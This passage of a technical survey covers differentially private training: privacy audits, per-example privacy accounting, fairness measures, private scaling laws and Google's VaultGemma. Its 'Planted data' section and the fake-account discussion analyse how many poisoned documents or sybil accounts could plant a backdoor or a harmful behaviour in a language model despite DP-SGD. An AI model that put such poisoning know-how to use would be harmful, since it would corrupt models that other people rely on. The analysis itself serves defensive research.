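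Text collected from the web often has no reliable author information. Chua and colleagues had to protect books instead of authors in their dataset of summaries because it didn't include the authors' names. Google's VaultGemma protects sequences of text. The CC-News experiments grouped text by web domain, but a domain can contain the work of hundreds of journalists, and one journalist may write for several domains. Adding the missing information can create another privacy problem. Ganesh and colleagues mention photographs, where a developer would have to identify people's faces to cap their contributions.

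Ponomareva and colleagues suggest that a larger unit, such as a whole hospital, may be more suitable for data from organisations. But they estimate that private fine-tuning of a language model typically needs at least tens of thousands of units, and few datasets include that many hospitals.

Deliberate fake accounts are a more serious problem than honest mistakes. If the heavy contributor spreads 100 records over 100 accounts, clipping per account again allows 100 of the 109 units of push. Similarly, an attacker who uploads the 250 poisoned documents from Souly and colleagues' experiments through 250 accounts instead of one gets 250 users' allowances per step. The privacy theorem still holds for each account, but its guarantee for the whole group weakens as the attacker adds accounts. DP-SGD cannot distinguish these accounts from 250 real people, so the limit on one person's influence is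 only as strong as the checks on who can open an account.

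## Testing the bound with attacks

An accountant gives an upper limit on ε, which holds if the proof and the code are correct. An audit gives a lower limit. The auditor attacks the training method and calculates the smallest ε that would allow the attack to succeed as often as it did. Audits of shuffled training have shown that some reported values of ε were too low.

### How an audit works

The auditor chooses a canary, such as a mislabelled photograph, and trains many models with it and many without it. A model usually has a lower loss on an example it trained on, so the auditor guesses "present" when a model's loss on the canary is below a threshold.

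Here is an example with invented numbers. The proved ε is 8, and the auditor trains 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without it. The auditor guesses "present" for 300 of the models that trained on the canary and for 20 of those that didn't, so the false-negative rate (FN) is 70% and the false-positive rate (FP) is 2%. Differential privacy limits how low the two error rates can be. Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Adversary Instantiation*, rearrange those limits to show that ε must be at least the larger of

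ln((1 − δ − FP) / FN) and ln((1 − δ − FN) / FP)

The second expression is ln(0.30/0.02), or about 2.7, but some of the attacker's success could be luck. With 95% confidence, the true error rates are at most 72.8% and 3.1%. Using these limits lowers the bound to about 2.2, which is the measured ε.

A measured ε of 2.2 is compatible with a proved ε of 8. If the developer had claimed an ε of 1, the audit would have been strong evidence of a mistake in the proof or the code. A low measured ε is much weaker evidence that training is private, because the auditor may have picked a poor canary.

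The number of models also limits how large an ε an audit can establish. Nasr, Song and colleagues calculate that an attacker who guessed right in all of 1,000 trials would show only that ε is at least 5.60.

### What the attacker can see and choose

The attacker in the privacy proof can see the model after every step and choose the canary's gradient directly. Both are realistic in federated learning, where participants receive intermediate models and compute their own updates. A developer who trains in one place can keep the intermediate models secret and compute all the gradients. An outsider can still plant an input, such as an image or a document, and study the finished model.

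An attacker who can choose a gradient directly has a big advantage over one who can only plant a canary image. The attacker can give the chosen gradient the full length C at every step and point it in a direction that the other examples barely use. With a canary image, the gradient is whatever the current model computes from it. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) found in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* that canary images generally gave weaker results late in training.

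### From loose audits to nearly tight ones

Early audits left a wide gap between the measured ε and the proved ε. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, first tried an existing poisoning attack on a model that classified pictures of clothing. The measured ε was at most 0.11 even when they clipped the gradients and added no noise, which makes the proved ε infinite. The attack relied on large gradients, which clipping shortens. They then designed planted examples whose effect was distinctive instead of large, and the measured ε came within a factor of about ten of the proved ε. Gupta and Oakley (2021), in *CY 7790 Lecture 17*, add that the measured ε rose when the models' starting parameters were less random.

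Nasr, Song and colleagues then compared six attackers of increasing power. The weakest could only query the finished model about an ordinary photograph, and showed that ε was at least 0.31 when the proved upper bound was 4. The most powerful saw every training step, chose the gradients, and chose the rest of the dataset and a learning rate of zero so that nothing else would move the model. It showed that ε was at least 3.6. Under the proof's own assumptions, a better privacy accountant could therefore lower the upper bound only slightly.

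Models aren't trained with a learning rate of zero in practice, so this left open whether the bound was also tight for normal data. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues showed that the bound is nearly tight for such data if the attacker chooses gradients and sees every training step. They also cut the number of training runs needed from thousands to two by treating each step as a separate observation and combining the results.

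Much of their improvement came from assuming that the attacker's error rates follow the bell-curve form of the guarantee. With that assumption, the error rates of 72.8% and 3.1% in the invented example imply a μ of at least 1.26, or an ε of about 5.7 at δ = 10^-5. The general formula gave an ε of 2.2 from the same guesses.

Audits like this are good at finding bugs. In one test, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues took code with a claimed ε of 1.27 and clipped the average gradient instead of each example's gradient. The audit showed that ε was above 35. They also audited finished models trained with per-example clipping but no noise. They measured an ε of 23.4 with C = 0.1 and 41.0 with C = 10. The highest value the audit could have shown was 44.0.

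### Auditing in one run

Training a large model even twice can be impractical. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) uses a single run with many canaries, each included or left out by a coin flip. An attacker then guesses from the trained model which canaries were included, and may skip any it is unsure about. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, each guess has at most a 73% chance of being right, so 800 correct guesses out of 1,000 would refute a claimed ε of 1. In the paper's experiment, one run showed that ε was at least 1.8, when the proved upper bound was 4.

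Some of that gap comes from the method. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) points out that this audit isn't tight even for a simple release with Gaussian noise. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) improves the statistics and reaches 63–84% of the theoretical limit for an attacker who sees every step.

One-run methods also make it possible to audit language models. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) audits them after training, using identifiers that occur naturally in the text. For a model with about a billion parameters and a proved ε of 5, one of its estimates of ε was 0.086.

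### Auditing only the final model

An attacker who sees only the final model used to detect very little leakage. In this setting, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues established a lower bound on ε of about 1.6 at best, when the proved upper bound was 8. They detected no leakage on a dataset of random pixels and labels.

Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, narrowed the gap between the measured and proved ε by choosing the starting parameters. The privacy proof holds for any starting point, so they first trained the model without privacy on similar data. Ordinary examples then had small gradients, which made the canary's influence easier to detect. With a proved ε of 10, replacing a random start with this one raised the measured ε from 0.69 to 4.96 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and from 3.41 to 6.48 on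 handwritten digits. With only 1,000 training examples, the measured ε was about 7 on both datasets.

This attacker is plausible because developers often fine-tune a public model on private data, and someone else may have made that model. But every training step in these audits used the whole dataset, so they don't test the protection that sampling gives.

Here are the main results so far. All of them use CIFAR-10 except the second, for which the attacker built the dataset.

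| Audit | Attacker sees | Attacker chooses | Proved ε | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr, Song and colleagues | Answers of the final model | Nothing | 4 | 0.31 |
| Nasr, Song and colleagues | Every step | Gradients and dataset | 4 | 3.6 |
| Nasr, Hayes and colleagues | Every step | Gradients | 8 | 5.8 to 7.1 |
| Nasr, Hayes and colleagues | Final model | An image | 8 | 1.6 |
| Steinke and colleagues, one run | Every step | Gradients | 4 | 1.8 |
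| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | Final model | An image and the starting parameters | 10 | 4.96 |

*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes another nearly tight audit of final models, by Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2025). In that audit, the attacker chooses the canary's gradients but sees none of the intermediate models. Keeping those models secret therefore gives little protection against someone who can submit gradients.

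These nearly tight results rely on two statistical shortcuts. Auditors often choose the guessing threshold and measure its success on the same models, which favours thresholds that succeed by chance. Many also assume the bell-curve form, but Modi and colleagues prove that this form can fail when training samples its data or when the attacker sees only the final model. For models trained on handwritten digits with a proved ε of 10, they measured an ε of 3.71 with both shortcuts and between 0.07 and 0.67 without them, depending on how many models they set aside to choose the threshold. The figures without the shortcuts are valid but very cautious because each audit used only 400 models.

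### A filter that lowers the measured ε

Modi and colleagues also asked whether a developer could lower the measured ε without weakening the proof. They run DP-SGD as usual and gradually remove the examples that stand out:

1. Give each example a score based only on that example and the current private model, such as the largest entry of its gradient.
2. After each pass through the data, select the few highest-scoring examples in each class.
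3. Set their gradients to zero for the rest of training.

Over 100 passes, this removed 8.3% of the handwritten digits and 10% of CIFAR-10.

This filter leaves the proved ε unchanged, although removing data could easily break a privacy proof because one record can affect whether others stay. Suppose four examples have scores of 9, 7, 4 and 2, and the filter removes the top two, leaving 4 and 2. If a canary with a score of 8 joins them, the filter removes 9 and 8, leaving 7, 4 and 2. The two filtered datasets differ only by the example with a score of 7, and the next step of DP-SGD hides any difference of one example.

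The argument works only if the canary doesn't change anyone else's score except through the private model. A filter that compared each gradient with the average for its class would violate this condition.

The table gives the measured ε for finished models with a proved ε of 10.

| Canary | Digits, no filter | Digits, filter | CIFAR-10, no filter | CIFAR-10, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled image | 2.45 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0 |
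| Image altered to mislead the model | 3.03 | 0 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| Jagielski and colleagues' canary | 3.46 | 0 | 2.93 | 0 |

For a blank image among the digits, the filter reduced the measured ε from 3.71 to 0. Accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points in 24 of 25 settings. In the other, which used a dataset of shopping records, it fell from 87.7% to 83.1%. The measured ε rose slightly in three settings, which Modi and colleagues think may be chance. They also tried to design an image that would evade the filter and still be detectable, but the filter caught it well before the end of training.

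The filter failed against attackers who choose gradients. In one test, 500 planted gradients stayed just below the level at which the filter removes examples, and the measured ε was 27.26 with or without the filter. That is the highest value an audit with 400 models can show, so the attacker told the models apart every time. Another attack planted two groups of gradients that cancelled each other out. The filter removed only one group, so nothing cancelled the other, and the measured ε rose from 4.43 to 27.26. These figures measure the combined effect of hundreds of planted gradients, so they don't contradict a proved ε of 10 for a single one. A developer who computes all the gradients can rule out attackers who choose them. Modi and colleagues couldn't reproduce the cancelling attack by planting inputs instead of gradients.

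The filter also removes people who are merely unusual. In a test with coloured digits, it removed every example of a minority that made up 0.5% of its class. When the minority made up 25%, it removed 3–4% of the minority, compared with about 1% of the majority. So the filter reduces outliers' influence partly by excluding them, which makes the data less balanced.

### Small influence or weak attacks

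When the measured ε is lower than the proved ε, the canary may have less influence than the proof allows, or the attack may fail to detect some of its influence. For the worst case, better attacks have repeatedly supported the second explanation. On CIFAR-10, a different starting point raised the measured ε from 0.69 to 4.96, so the lower value greatly understated the influence that DP-SGD allows.

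But changing the starting point also changes the training run. The canary may really have had little influence on models that started from random parameters, and much more on models that started from parameters chosen to expose it. Each measurement could then be roughly right for its own kind of run, while the proof has to cover both. The low figure for an ordinary photograph also suggests that typical records have far less influence than the limit allows, although a weak attack can't confirm that.

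Once the filter removes a canary, the canary's gradient is zero and its influence shrinks, so an audit may detect little if the filter acts early. That result doesn't show how much influence an example has if it stays just below the threshold. Modi and colleagues accept that either the true ε is lower than the theory predicts or the audits need to improve. A developer who uses the filter can still promise only the proved ε.

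### Planted data

Poisoning and auditing both involve planting examples and looking for a change in the model. An auditor only needs to detect the change, while a poisoner needs it to be harmful. If planted records can hardly change the probability of any outcome, that includes the outcome the poisoner wants.

The limit weakens quickly as the poisoner adds records. Suppose that without the planted records, a model has a probability p of learning some harmful behaviour. If one record has a bell-curve guarantee of μ, then k planted records can raise the probability to at most

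Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + kμ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The table applies this to the example run from the accounting section, where μ is about 0.25, with p = 0.1%.

| Planted records | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23% |
| 5 | 3.3% |
| 10 | 28% |
| 20 | 97% |

In 2019, Ma and colleagues proposed differential privacy as a defence against poisoning. According to Jagielski and colleagues, Ma's group attacked ridge regression and logistic regression models, which are simpler than neural networks and were made private by adding noise to the finished model or to the function being minimised. In 2020, Hong and colleagues found that DP-SGD defended well against existing poisoning attacks on neural networks.

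Clipping may provide much of the protection against the standard attack, since it weakened that attack even without noise in tests by Jagielski and colleagues. Gupta and Oakley report that an attack Jagielski and colleagues designed to account for clipping did 3.84 times as well as the standard one, on average, on the clothing pictures. Resistance to older attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe from an attacker who knows the developer uses DP-SGD.

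Modi and colleagues' tests give some idea of how the influence of planted records adds up. On CIFAR-10, with a proved ε of 10 per record, the measured ε was 0.47 for one mislabelled image and 3.54 for a group of 500. The filter reduced the group's figure to 2.67. The simple group rule allows an ε of 5,000 for the group, so these images had far less detectable influence than the worst case. However, their wrong labels were random, whereas a poisoner would design them all to have the same effect on the model.

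Souly and colleagues planted their backdoor with 250 documents in models trained without DP-SGD, so their result doesn't show how many documents an attacker would need against DP-SGD. The example run's guarantee gives no useful protection against a group of that size, but a much larger run that uses each document only once could protect against it better. For example, a developer could train on 100 million documents once, in batches of 1,000 with σ = 1. By the bell-curve approximation, μ would be about 0.004 for one document and 1.04 for 250. A behaviour with a probability of 0.1% without the 250 documents could then have a probability of at most about 2% with them. This would be a defence against an attack of that size if the model were still useful after training with so much noise.

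The limit would also be easy to lose. With batches of 100,000 and the same σ, μ for the 250 documents would be about 10, making the limit useless. Planting 2,500 documents instead, still only 0.0025% of the data, would have the same effect. Clipping per user would help only if the attacker posted all the documents from one account.

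## How much influence each record has in practice

The clipping norm C and the guarantee ε are both upper limits, and many examples never come close to them. An example whose gradients stay short throughout training can't influence the model as much as ε allows. Audits detected little influence from ordinary photographs, but the attacks they used may have been too weak. A developer with the training data can get more direct evidence by measuring the length of each example's gradient.

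### Charging each example for its own gradients

An ordinary accountant charges every example as if its gradient had length C at every step. In the batch of four, this is right for examples 2 and 3, whose clipped gradients have length 1, but examples 1 and 4 have lengths of only 0.5 and 0.6. Feldman and Zrnic (2020), in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, showed how to charge each example for its actual gradients. For a step that uses the whole dataset, an example with clipped gradient g has a Rényi cost of

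α‖g‖² / (2σ²C²)

Because the formula squares the length, example 1 has a quarter of the full privacy loss and example 4 has 36% of it. Random sampling makes the formula more complicated, but short gradients reduce the privacy loss by about as much. In the example run from the accounting section, a record whose gradients always had half the permitted length would have an ε of roughly 0.5 instead of 1.08.

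Adding up these privacy losses takes a new theorem. Ordinary composition requires the developer to know each step's privacy loss in advance, but an example's next gradient depends on the current model, and therefore on all the earlier noise. If the developer assumed the worst possible model at every step, the privacy loss would again be that of a gradient of length C. Feldman and Zrnic proved that a running total is still valid if no example's total can exceed a preset limit. They enforce the limit with a filter, which shortens an example's gradient when it would exceed the limit and drops the example once it has reached the limit.

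The test of the filter used handwritten digits, with the whole dataset at every step. For ε = 0.3, C was 10 and the budget covered 112 steps for an example whose gradients were always at that full length. An example with gradients of length 5 could last for 448 steps. After step 112, training continued for up to 35 steps with the examples that still had budget. This raised accuracy only from 93.3% to 93.6%, and at ε = 1 it didn't help. In these well-tuned runs, the examples that had run out tended to be hard to classify, so the extra steps mostly covered what the model had already learned. When C was 50% too high, far more examples had budget left, and the filter raised accuracy from 84.5% to 92.3%.

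The filter gives everyone the same guarantee. A developer can also give people different guarantees on purpose. *INO-SGD* (2026) describes methods that do this by setting a separate sampling rate or clipping norm for each person.

### The spread of individual ε

Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, ran DP-SGD as usual and calculated a separate ε for every training example. An exact calculation is very slow because it needs every example's gradient length at every step, including examples outside the batch. They instead measured all the lengths three times per pass through the data and reused them in between. In a check on 1,000 random examples, estimates of this kind correlated above 0.99 with the exact values.

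The table shows the results for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.24 | 0.43 | 1.68 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.71 | 6.73 | 7.8 | 7.8 |

On CIFAR-10, seeing the model could multiply an attacker's odds by at most about 15 for an example at the 10th percentile and by at most about 840 for the median example. About 35% of the CIFAR-10 photographs reached the ceiling, compared with about 3% of the digits. Yu and colleagues suggest that the loss falls quickly on an easy task, so the gradients soon become short. They also trained models to classify the gender of faces in UTKFace, a dataset of about 15,000 photographs, and the individual values ranged from 0.1 to 4.5.

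Examples that the model fitted poorly at the end of training had the highest ε. The correlation between an example's ε and the logarithm of its final loss was above 0.9 on every task. Groups showed the same pattern. The average ε was 44.2% higher for cats than for automobiles in CIFAR-10, and 35.1% higher for Asian faces than for Indian faces in the gender task. Cats and Asian faces also had the lowest test accuracy on their respective tasks.

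Rarity doesn't explain all of this. CIFAR-10 contains as many cats as automobiles, but cats are harder to recognise. UTKFace had 7,000 White faces but only about 2,000 Asian faces and 2,800 Indian faces.

The clipping norm C also affects how much ε varies between records, even when the overall guarantee that a developer reports stays the same. Yu and colleagues trained a smaller network on CIFAR-10 with C set to several multiples of the median gradient length at the start of training. At 0.1 times the median, nearly 70% of examples reached the ceiling set by that guarantee. At 1.5 times the median, only about 2% did, because the noise grows with C and hides short gradients better. Lowering C from 1.5 to 0.5 times the median raised the average ε from 4.8 to 7.4 for cats but only from 4.2 to 5.5 for ships, which tripled the gap between the two classes.

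A simple attack supports this ranking, but only for models trained without differential privacy. It correctly identified whether a photograph was in the training data 79.7% of the time for cats and 61.4% of the time for ships. Against the private models, it did little better than guessing for any class.

### Guarantees for a particular dataset

Yu and colleagues' values apply only to the sequence of models produced in one training run. In another run, the same example might have had longer gradients. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Gradients Look Alike*, criticise this as a weaker guarantee and derive a guarantee that accounts for the randomness of training. Their per-instance guarantee covers only one pair of neighbouring datasets, a particular dataset with and without one particular example.

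Their composition theorem replaces the worst-case privacy loss at each step with a kind of average over the models that training is likely to reach, giving extra weight to models with high privacy loss. They estimated this average by training ten times. Because the theorem uses Rényi privacy losses of up to twice the usual order, its bound for early steps can be higher than an ordinary accountant's. Its bound is lower for later steps, when many gradients have become short.

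On digits and CIFAR-10, many examples had stronger privacy guarantees than the ordinary analysis gives, and for some the ε was more than ten times smaller. Photographs that the model classified correctly were better protected on average than those it misclassified, especially near the end of training. For some of the best-protected digits, each training step revealed less with the noise set for an overall ε of 10 than with the heavier noise set for an ε of 1. This is probably because the model trained with less noise learned these digits so well that their gradients almost vanished.

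Thudi and colleagues attribute the better guarantees to the similarity of many examples' gradients, but in standard DP-SGD this similarity has no direct effect. Suppose 99 examples in a batch have identical gradients and a developer adds a hundredth with the same gradient. The average gradient stays the same, but the sum grows by one full gradient. DP-SGD divides the sum by a fixed number, so the hundredth example counts as much as any other. Its guarantee improves only if its own gradient is short. Similar data can still help indirectly, since a model that has learned from 99 similar examples probably already fits the hundredth, which makes its gradient short.

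Similarity helps directly if training divides by the actual number of examples in the batch. With this variant, the per-instance bounds were more than ten times better than the ordinary ones from the middle of training onwards, and larger batches improved them further. But in the worst case one example can move the average gradient by C instead of C/L, so an ordinary guarantee would need far more noise.

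All of these values are still upper limits on influence. They depend on the length of an example's gradients, and a long gradient may have little lasting effect if other examples repeat it or cancel it out. An example with an ε of 0.1 can't have had much influence, but others under the same common limit could have had far more. These studies suggest that people's actual influence is unequal under a common limit, and that rare or hard examples tend to come closer to that limit.

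### Why developers can't simply publish the values

An individual ε can reveal something about the record behind it. If a hospital published each patient's value, a high one would suggest that the patient's record was unusual. Feldman and Zrnic, as well as Yu and colleagues, point out that a developer can safely tell each person their own value, because calculating it requires only that person's record and the noisy models, which already protect everybody else. The same reasoning doesn't apply to per-instance values, which can depend on the whole dataset.

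Summary statistics are easy to publish with a little noise. For an additional ε of 0.1, Yu and colleagues could release the average for the digits as 0.681 instead of the true 0.686.

Using per-instance guarantees to change training can also weaken privacy. If a developer drops the examples with the worst guarantees and trains again, one person's data may affect whose data the developer drops, and the ordinary ε for the second run doesn't account for this. Feldman and Zrnic's filter avoids the problem because whether it drops an example depends only on that example and the noisy models.

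Yu and colleagues warn that giving more weight to examples on which the model performs poorly, a common way to improve accuracy for a neglected group, would widen the differences in privacy. People who learn that their ε is high may also ask the developer to delete their data, which can weaken the protection of those who remain.

### The Privacy-Cost Equity Ratio

Naidu (2026), in *Privacy Cost as Equity Input*, asks whether groups that bear more privacy risk also get more benefit from a model. The proposed measure, the Privacy-Cost Equity Ratio (PCER), is

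PCER = R / max(h, η)

R is the share of a group that receives a positive prediction, such as "high income". The overfitting gap h is the model's accuracy on the group's training data minus its accuracy on new data from the same group, or zero if the difference is negative. The floor η, normally 0.001, prevents division by zero. If a model gives a positive prediction to 30% of a group and has an overfitting gap of 1 percentage point, the group's PCER is 0.30 / 0.01 = 30.

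A model passes if both groups have the same PCER. This assumes that people who involuntarily bear more risk deserve proportionally more benefit, which Naidu presents as one ethical position among several. Someone who thinks the risk itself should be equal could compare the groups' overfitting gaps instead.

The overfitting gap is only an indirect measure of exposure. It limits the success of a simple attack based on low losses, but stronger attacks may do better. Because the gap is a group average, it can also hide a few people whose records the model has memorised.

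Naidu trained small networks 50 times at each privacy level in six settings:

- Adult Income, by sex and by race
- ACS Income 2018, a larger income dataset, by sex and by race
- COMPAS, which records whether defendants reoffended, by race
- Bias in Bios, by gender, where the model reads a biography and predicts whether its subject is a professor or a nurse

In COMPAS, a positive prediction means that the model expects someone to reoffend, so R measures harm instead of benefit. At ε = 5, PCER was on average 169 points higher for African-American defendants than for others. Naidu calls this a double disadvantage, with more harmful predictions and greater privacy exposure. African-American defendants did receive the harmful prediction more often, by about 23 percentage points. But the results don't show that they were more exposed, since the average overfitting gap was 0.65 percentage points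 for both groups and the direct attack did no better than chance on either. PCER is also hard to interpret when R is a harm, because greater exposure would lower a group's PCER and make the group seem better off.

PCER fails under very strong privacy. If both overfitting gaps are below the floor η, the difference in PCER is the difference in prediction rates divided by η. Naidu therefore treats the results at ε = 0.1 as uninformative and proposes checking whether making η ten times smaller makes the difference about ten times larger. If it does, the floor is determining the result. The table applies this check to COMPAS. Negative numbers mean a higher PCER for African-American defendants.

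| Floor η | Difference at ε = 0.1 | Difference at ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.3 | −2.3 |
| 0.01 | −8.9 | −19.9 |
| 0.001 | −64 | −169 |
| 0.0001 | −582 | −1,562 |

The result at ε = 5 depends on the floor about as much as the result at ε = 0.1, but its direction varies less between runs. The floor also affects the comparison by race in Adult Income. With η = 0.001, the groups' PCERs were closest without differential privacy, which Naidu presents as a reversal of the usual fairness ranking. With η = 0.01, they were closer at ε = 0.5 and above than without differential privacy, so the reversal disappears.

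The overfitting gaps in Bias in Bios are the clearest sign of unequal exposure. Without differential privacy, the gap was 4.5 percentage points for women and 2.9 for men. Even a loose guarantee of ε = 10 removed most of the gap, leaving 0.8 points for women and 0.5 for men.

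## What private training costs in accuracy and computing

Privately trained models are usually less accurate than ordinary ones, mainly because of the noise. Larger batches recover some of the accuracy but require more computation at every training step.

### Noise and batch size

With a clipping norm of 1 and an expected batch size of L, the noise in DP-SGD's average gradient has a standard deviation of σ/L. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this the noise-batch ratio.

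Noise is added to every parameter, so the noise vector is longer in larger models. In a model with a billion parameters and σ = 0.6, batches of 1,000 give each parameter noise of about 0.0006, and the whole noise vector has a length of about 19. The average clipped gradient has a length of at most 1. With batches of 500,000, the noise vector's length is only about 0.04. Training can progress even when the noise is longer than the gradient, because noise from different steps partly cancels, but it takes more steps, and each step adds to the privacy loss.

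Larger batches don't always help, because they use each example more often. In the example run from the accounting section, doubling the batch size would raise q from 0.01 to 0.02. To keep the same guarantee, the developer would have to raise σ from 4 to about 7.9, so the noise-batch ratio would fall by only about 1%. Larger batches help much more when σ is below about 1, where a small increase in σ greatly strengthens the guarantee.

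More data makes larger batches useful again. If the example run had twice as many records and twice the batch size, q and σ would stay the same and the noise-batch ratio would halve. McKenna and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ran a privacy accountant over many settings. Increasing the batch size, the dataset size or ε alone soon stopped lowering the ratio, but increasing the batch size together with either of the other two kept lowering it.

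### Scaling laws

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from the resources used to train it. Developers use scaling laws to decide how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training text. For training without differential privacy, a common rule is to use 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter.

To find out how DP-SGD changes this, McKenna and colleagues trained versions of BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words. The models had between 4.5 million and 778 million parameters. For each size, the team tried 18 noise-batch ratios from 2^-23 to 2^-6, as well as training without noise, and recorded the loss over as many as 128,000 steps. They extended the curves to longer runs with the formula

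loss = E + A/T^α

where T is the number of steps. They fitted the constants E, A and α separately for each model size and noise level, and interpolated between the settings they had tested. The result is a function that predicts the loss from the model size, the number of steps and the noise-batch ratio.

They then listed the combinations of model size, batch size and steps that use the same amount of computing, which they estimated as

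6 × parameters × batch size × tokens per example × steps

For each combination, a privacy accountant calculated the noise-batch ratio required for a chosen ε and dataset size, and the fitted function gave the expected loss. This method assumes that batch size affects the loss only through this ratio. All the actual training used batches of 1,024, and the team thinks the assumption may understate the benefit of larger batches.

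Under a fixed budget, a developer who wants larger batches has to accept a smaller model or fewer steps. Here are three ways to spend 10^19 arithmetic operations:

| Parameters | Batch size | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 335 million | 1,295 | 7,500 |
| 41 million | 15,879 | 5,000 |
| 4.5 million | 283,061 | 2,500 |

The first is close to what scaling laws for ordinary training recommend, but it did very badly at most privacy levels with 10 million people in the dataset. The best combination depended on ε, and choosing the best one for each ε matched the best of these three with a fifth of the computing.

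The best private models were much smaller than the best ordinary ones. With 10^22 operations, the best model had about 100 million parameters under differential privacy and about 10 billion without it. For ε between 1 and 10, the best private runs typically used 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter, counting repeats. Even at ε = 1,000, a guarantee too loose to protect meaningfully against an attacker guessing who was in the data, the best token ratios were more like those for ε = 1 than those for training without noise.

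Extra computing also helps little beyond a certain point. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, the loss hardly improved beyond about 10^20 operations and a model of 114 million parameters. McKenna and colleagues suggested using data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and about 10^23 operations to train a billion-parameter model well.

### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with about a billion parameters, trained from scratch with DP-SGD. As of December 2026, it still appears to be the largest openly released model trained this way. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report training it on the same 13 trillion tokens as Google's earlier Gemma 2. They cut the text into sequences of 1,024 tokens and drew batches by truncated Poisson sampling, averaging 517,989 sequences each.

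Training took 100,000 steps with σ at about 0.61 and used about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats. That is about 53,000 tokens per parameter, more than 2,500 times the usual recommendation. For each update, each of 2,048 chips processed 64 batches of four sequences. The final loss was within 1% of the prediction from an improved version of the scaling laws.

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^-10. The table compares its test scores, in percent, with those of two models trained without differential privacy.

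| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

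VaultGemma did worse than Gemma 3 on every test, and the gap was largest in general knowledge. On the harder science questions, which mostly have four options, it scored barely above guessing. Overall, it was closer to GPT-2, a 2019 model, than to Gemma 3. In Google's announcement, Sinha and McKenna (2025) wrote that it was about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier.

Gemma 3 is also a newer design, so differential privacy may not explain the whole gap. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) compares VaultGemma with GPT-2 and with a version of Gemma 2 that had the same mix of training data as VaultGemma but twice as many parameters. Each model wrote Wikipedia articles, and another language model checked what share of the claims the real articles supported. On AI topics, the share was 43% for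 VaultGemma, 49% for Gemma 2 and 28% for GPT-2. On science topics, it was about 40%, 50% and 39%. VaultGemma did only about as well as GPT-2 on science, although its training data probably included the real articles and GPT-2's could not have.

### What VaultGemma's guarantee covers

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, so it does not limit the combined influence of a person or text that appears in many sequences. A long document fills several sequences, and the data preparation could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted as a separate unit.

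For seven copies of one sequence, the simple group rule raises ε from 2 to 14. For thirteen sequences (roughly 10,000 words), δ exceeds 1 and the rule gives no limit. A more precise calculation might give a better bound, but someone who wrote hundreds of web pages has no stated guarantee for their work as a whole. Sinha and McKenna say that user-level privacy would be a better choice where the developer knows which data belongs to which user. The experiments with user-level training showed that this usually takes more noise or less data.

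VaultGemma's developers also tested whether it had memorised its training data. They took about a million samples, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it produced the next 50, counting a match if the output differed by at most 10%. Every earlier Gemma model reproduced some text, but they detected none from VaultGemma. Other researchers have since reported that it reproduces some training text when tested on different sequences. This needn't contradict the guarantee, since a passage that occurs in many sequences can have a large combined influence.

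Private training also makes rare facts harder to learn. According to Sinha and McKenna, VaultGemma has essentially not learned a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but can generally learn one that appears in many. The number of repetitions needed depends on the noise. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, and repeated some more often than others. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass for the model to learn it. At ε = 13 and below, the model learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 900 times in total.

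That experiment used a small synthetic dataset, so its numbers don't apply to VaultGemma, whose very large batches reduce the effect of the noise much more. It does show that a fact can be too rare for a model to learn even when many people share it. Preventing one person from teaching a model something may also prevent several hundred people from doing so.

### Starting from a public model

Most developers avoid much of the loss in accuracy by starting with a model trained on public data without differential privacy, then using DP-SGD only to fine-tune it on sensitive data. The model has already learned grammar or the appearance of common objects from the public data, so it has less to learn from the sensitive data.

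*Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) compares private models on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 categories. The best private model trained from scratch had an accuracy of about 39% at ε = 8. A model first trained on 4 billion public images reached 86.8% at a much stricter ε of 1, about the same accuracy as the best model trained on ImageNet alone without privacy.

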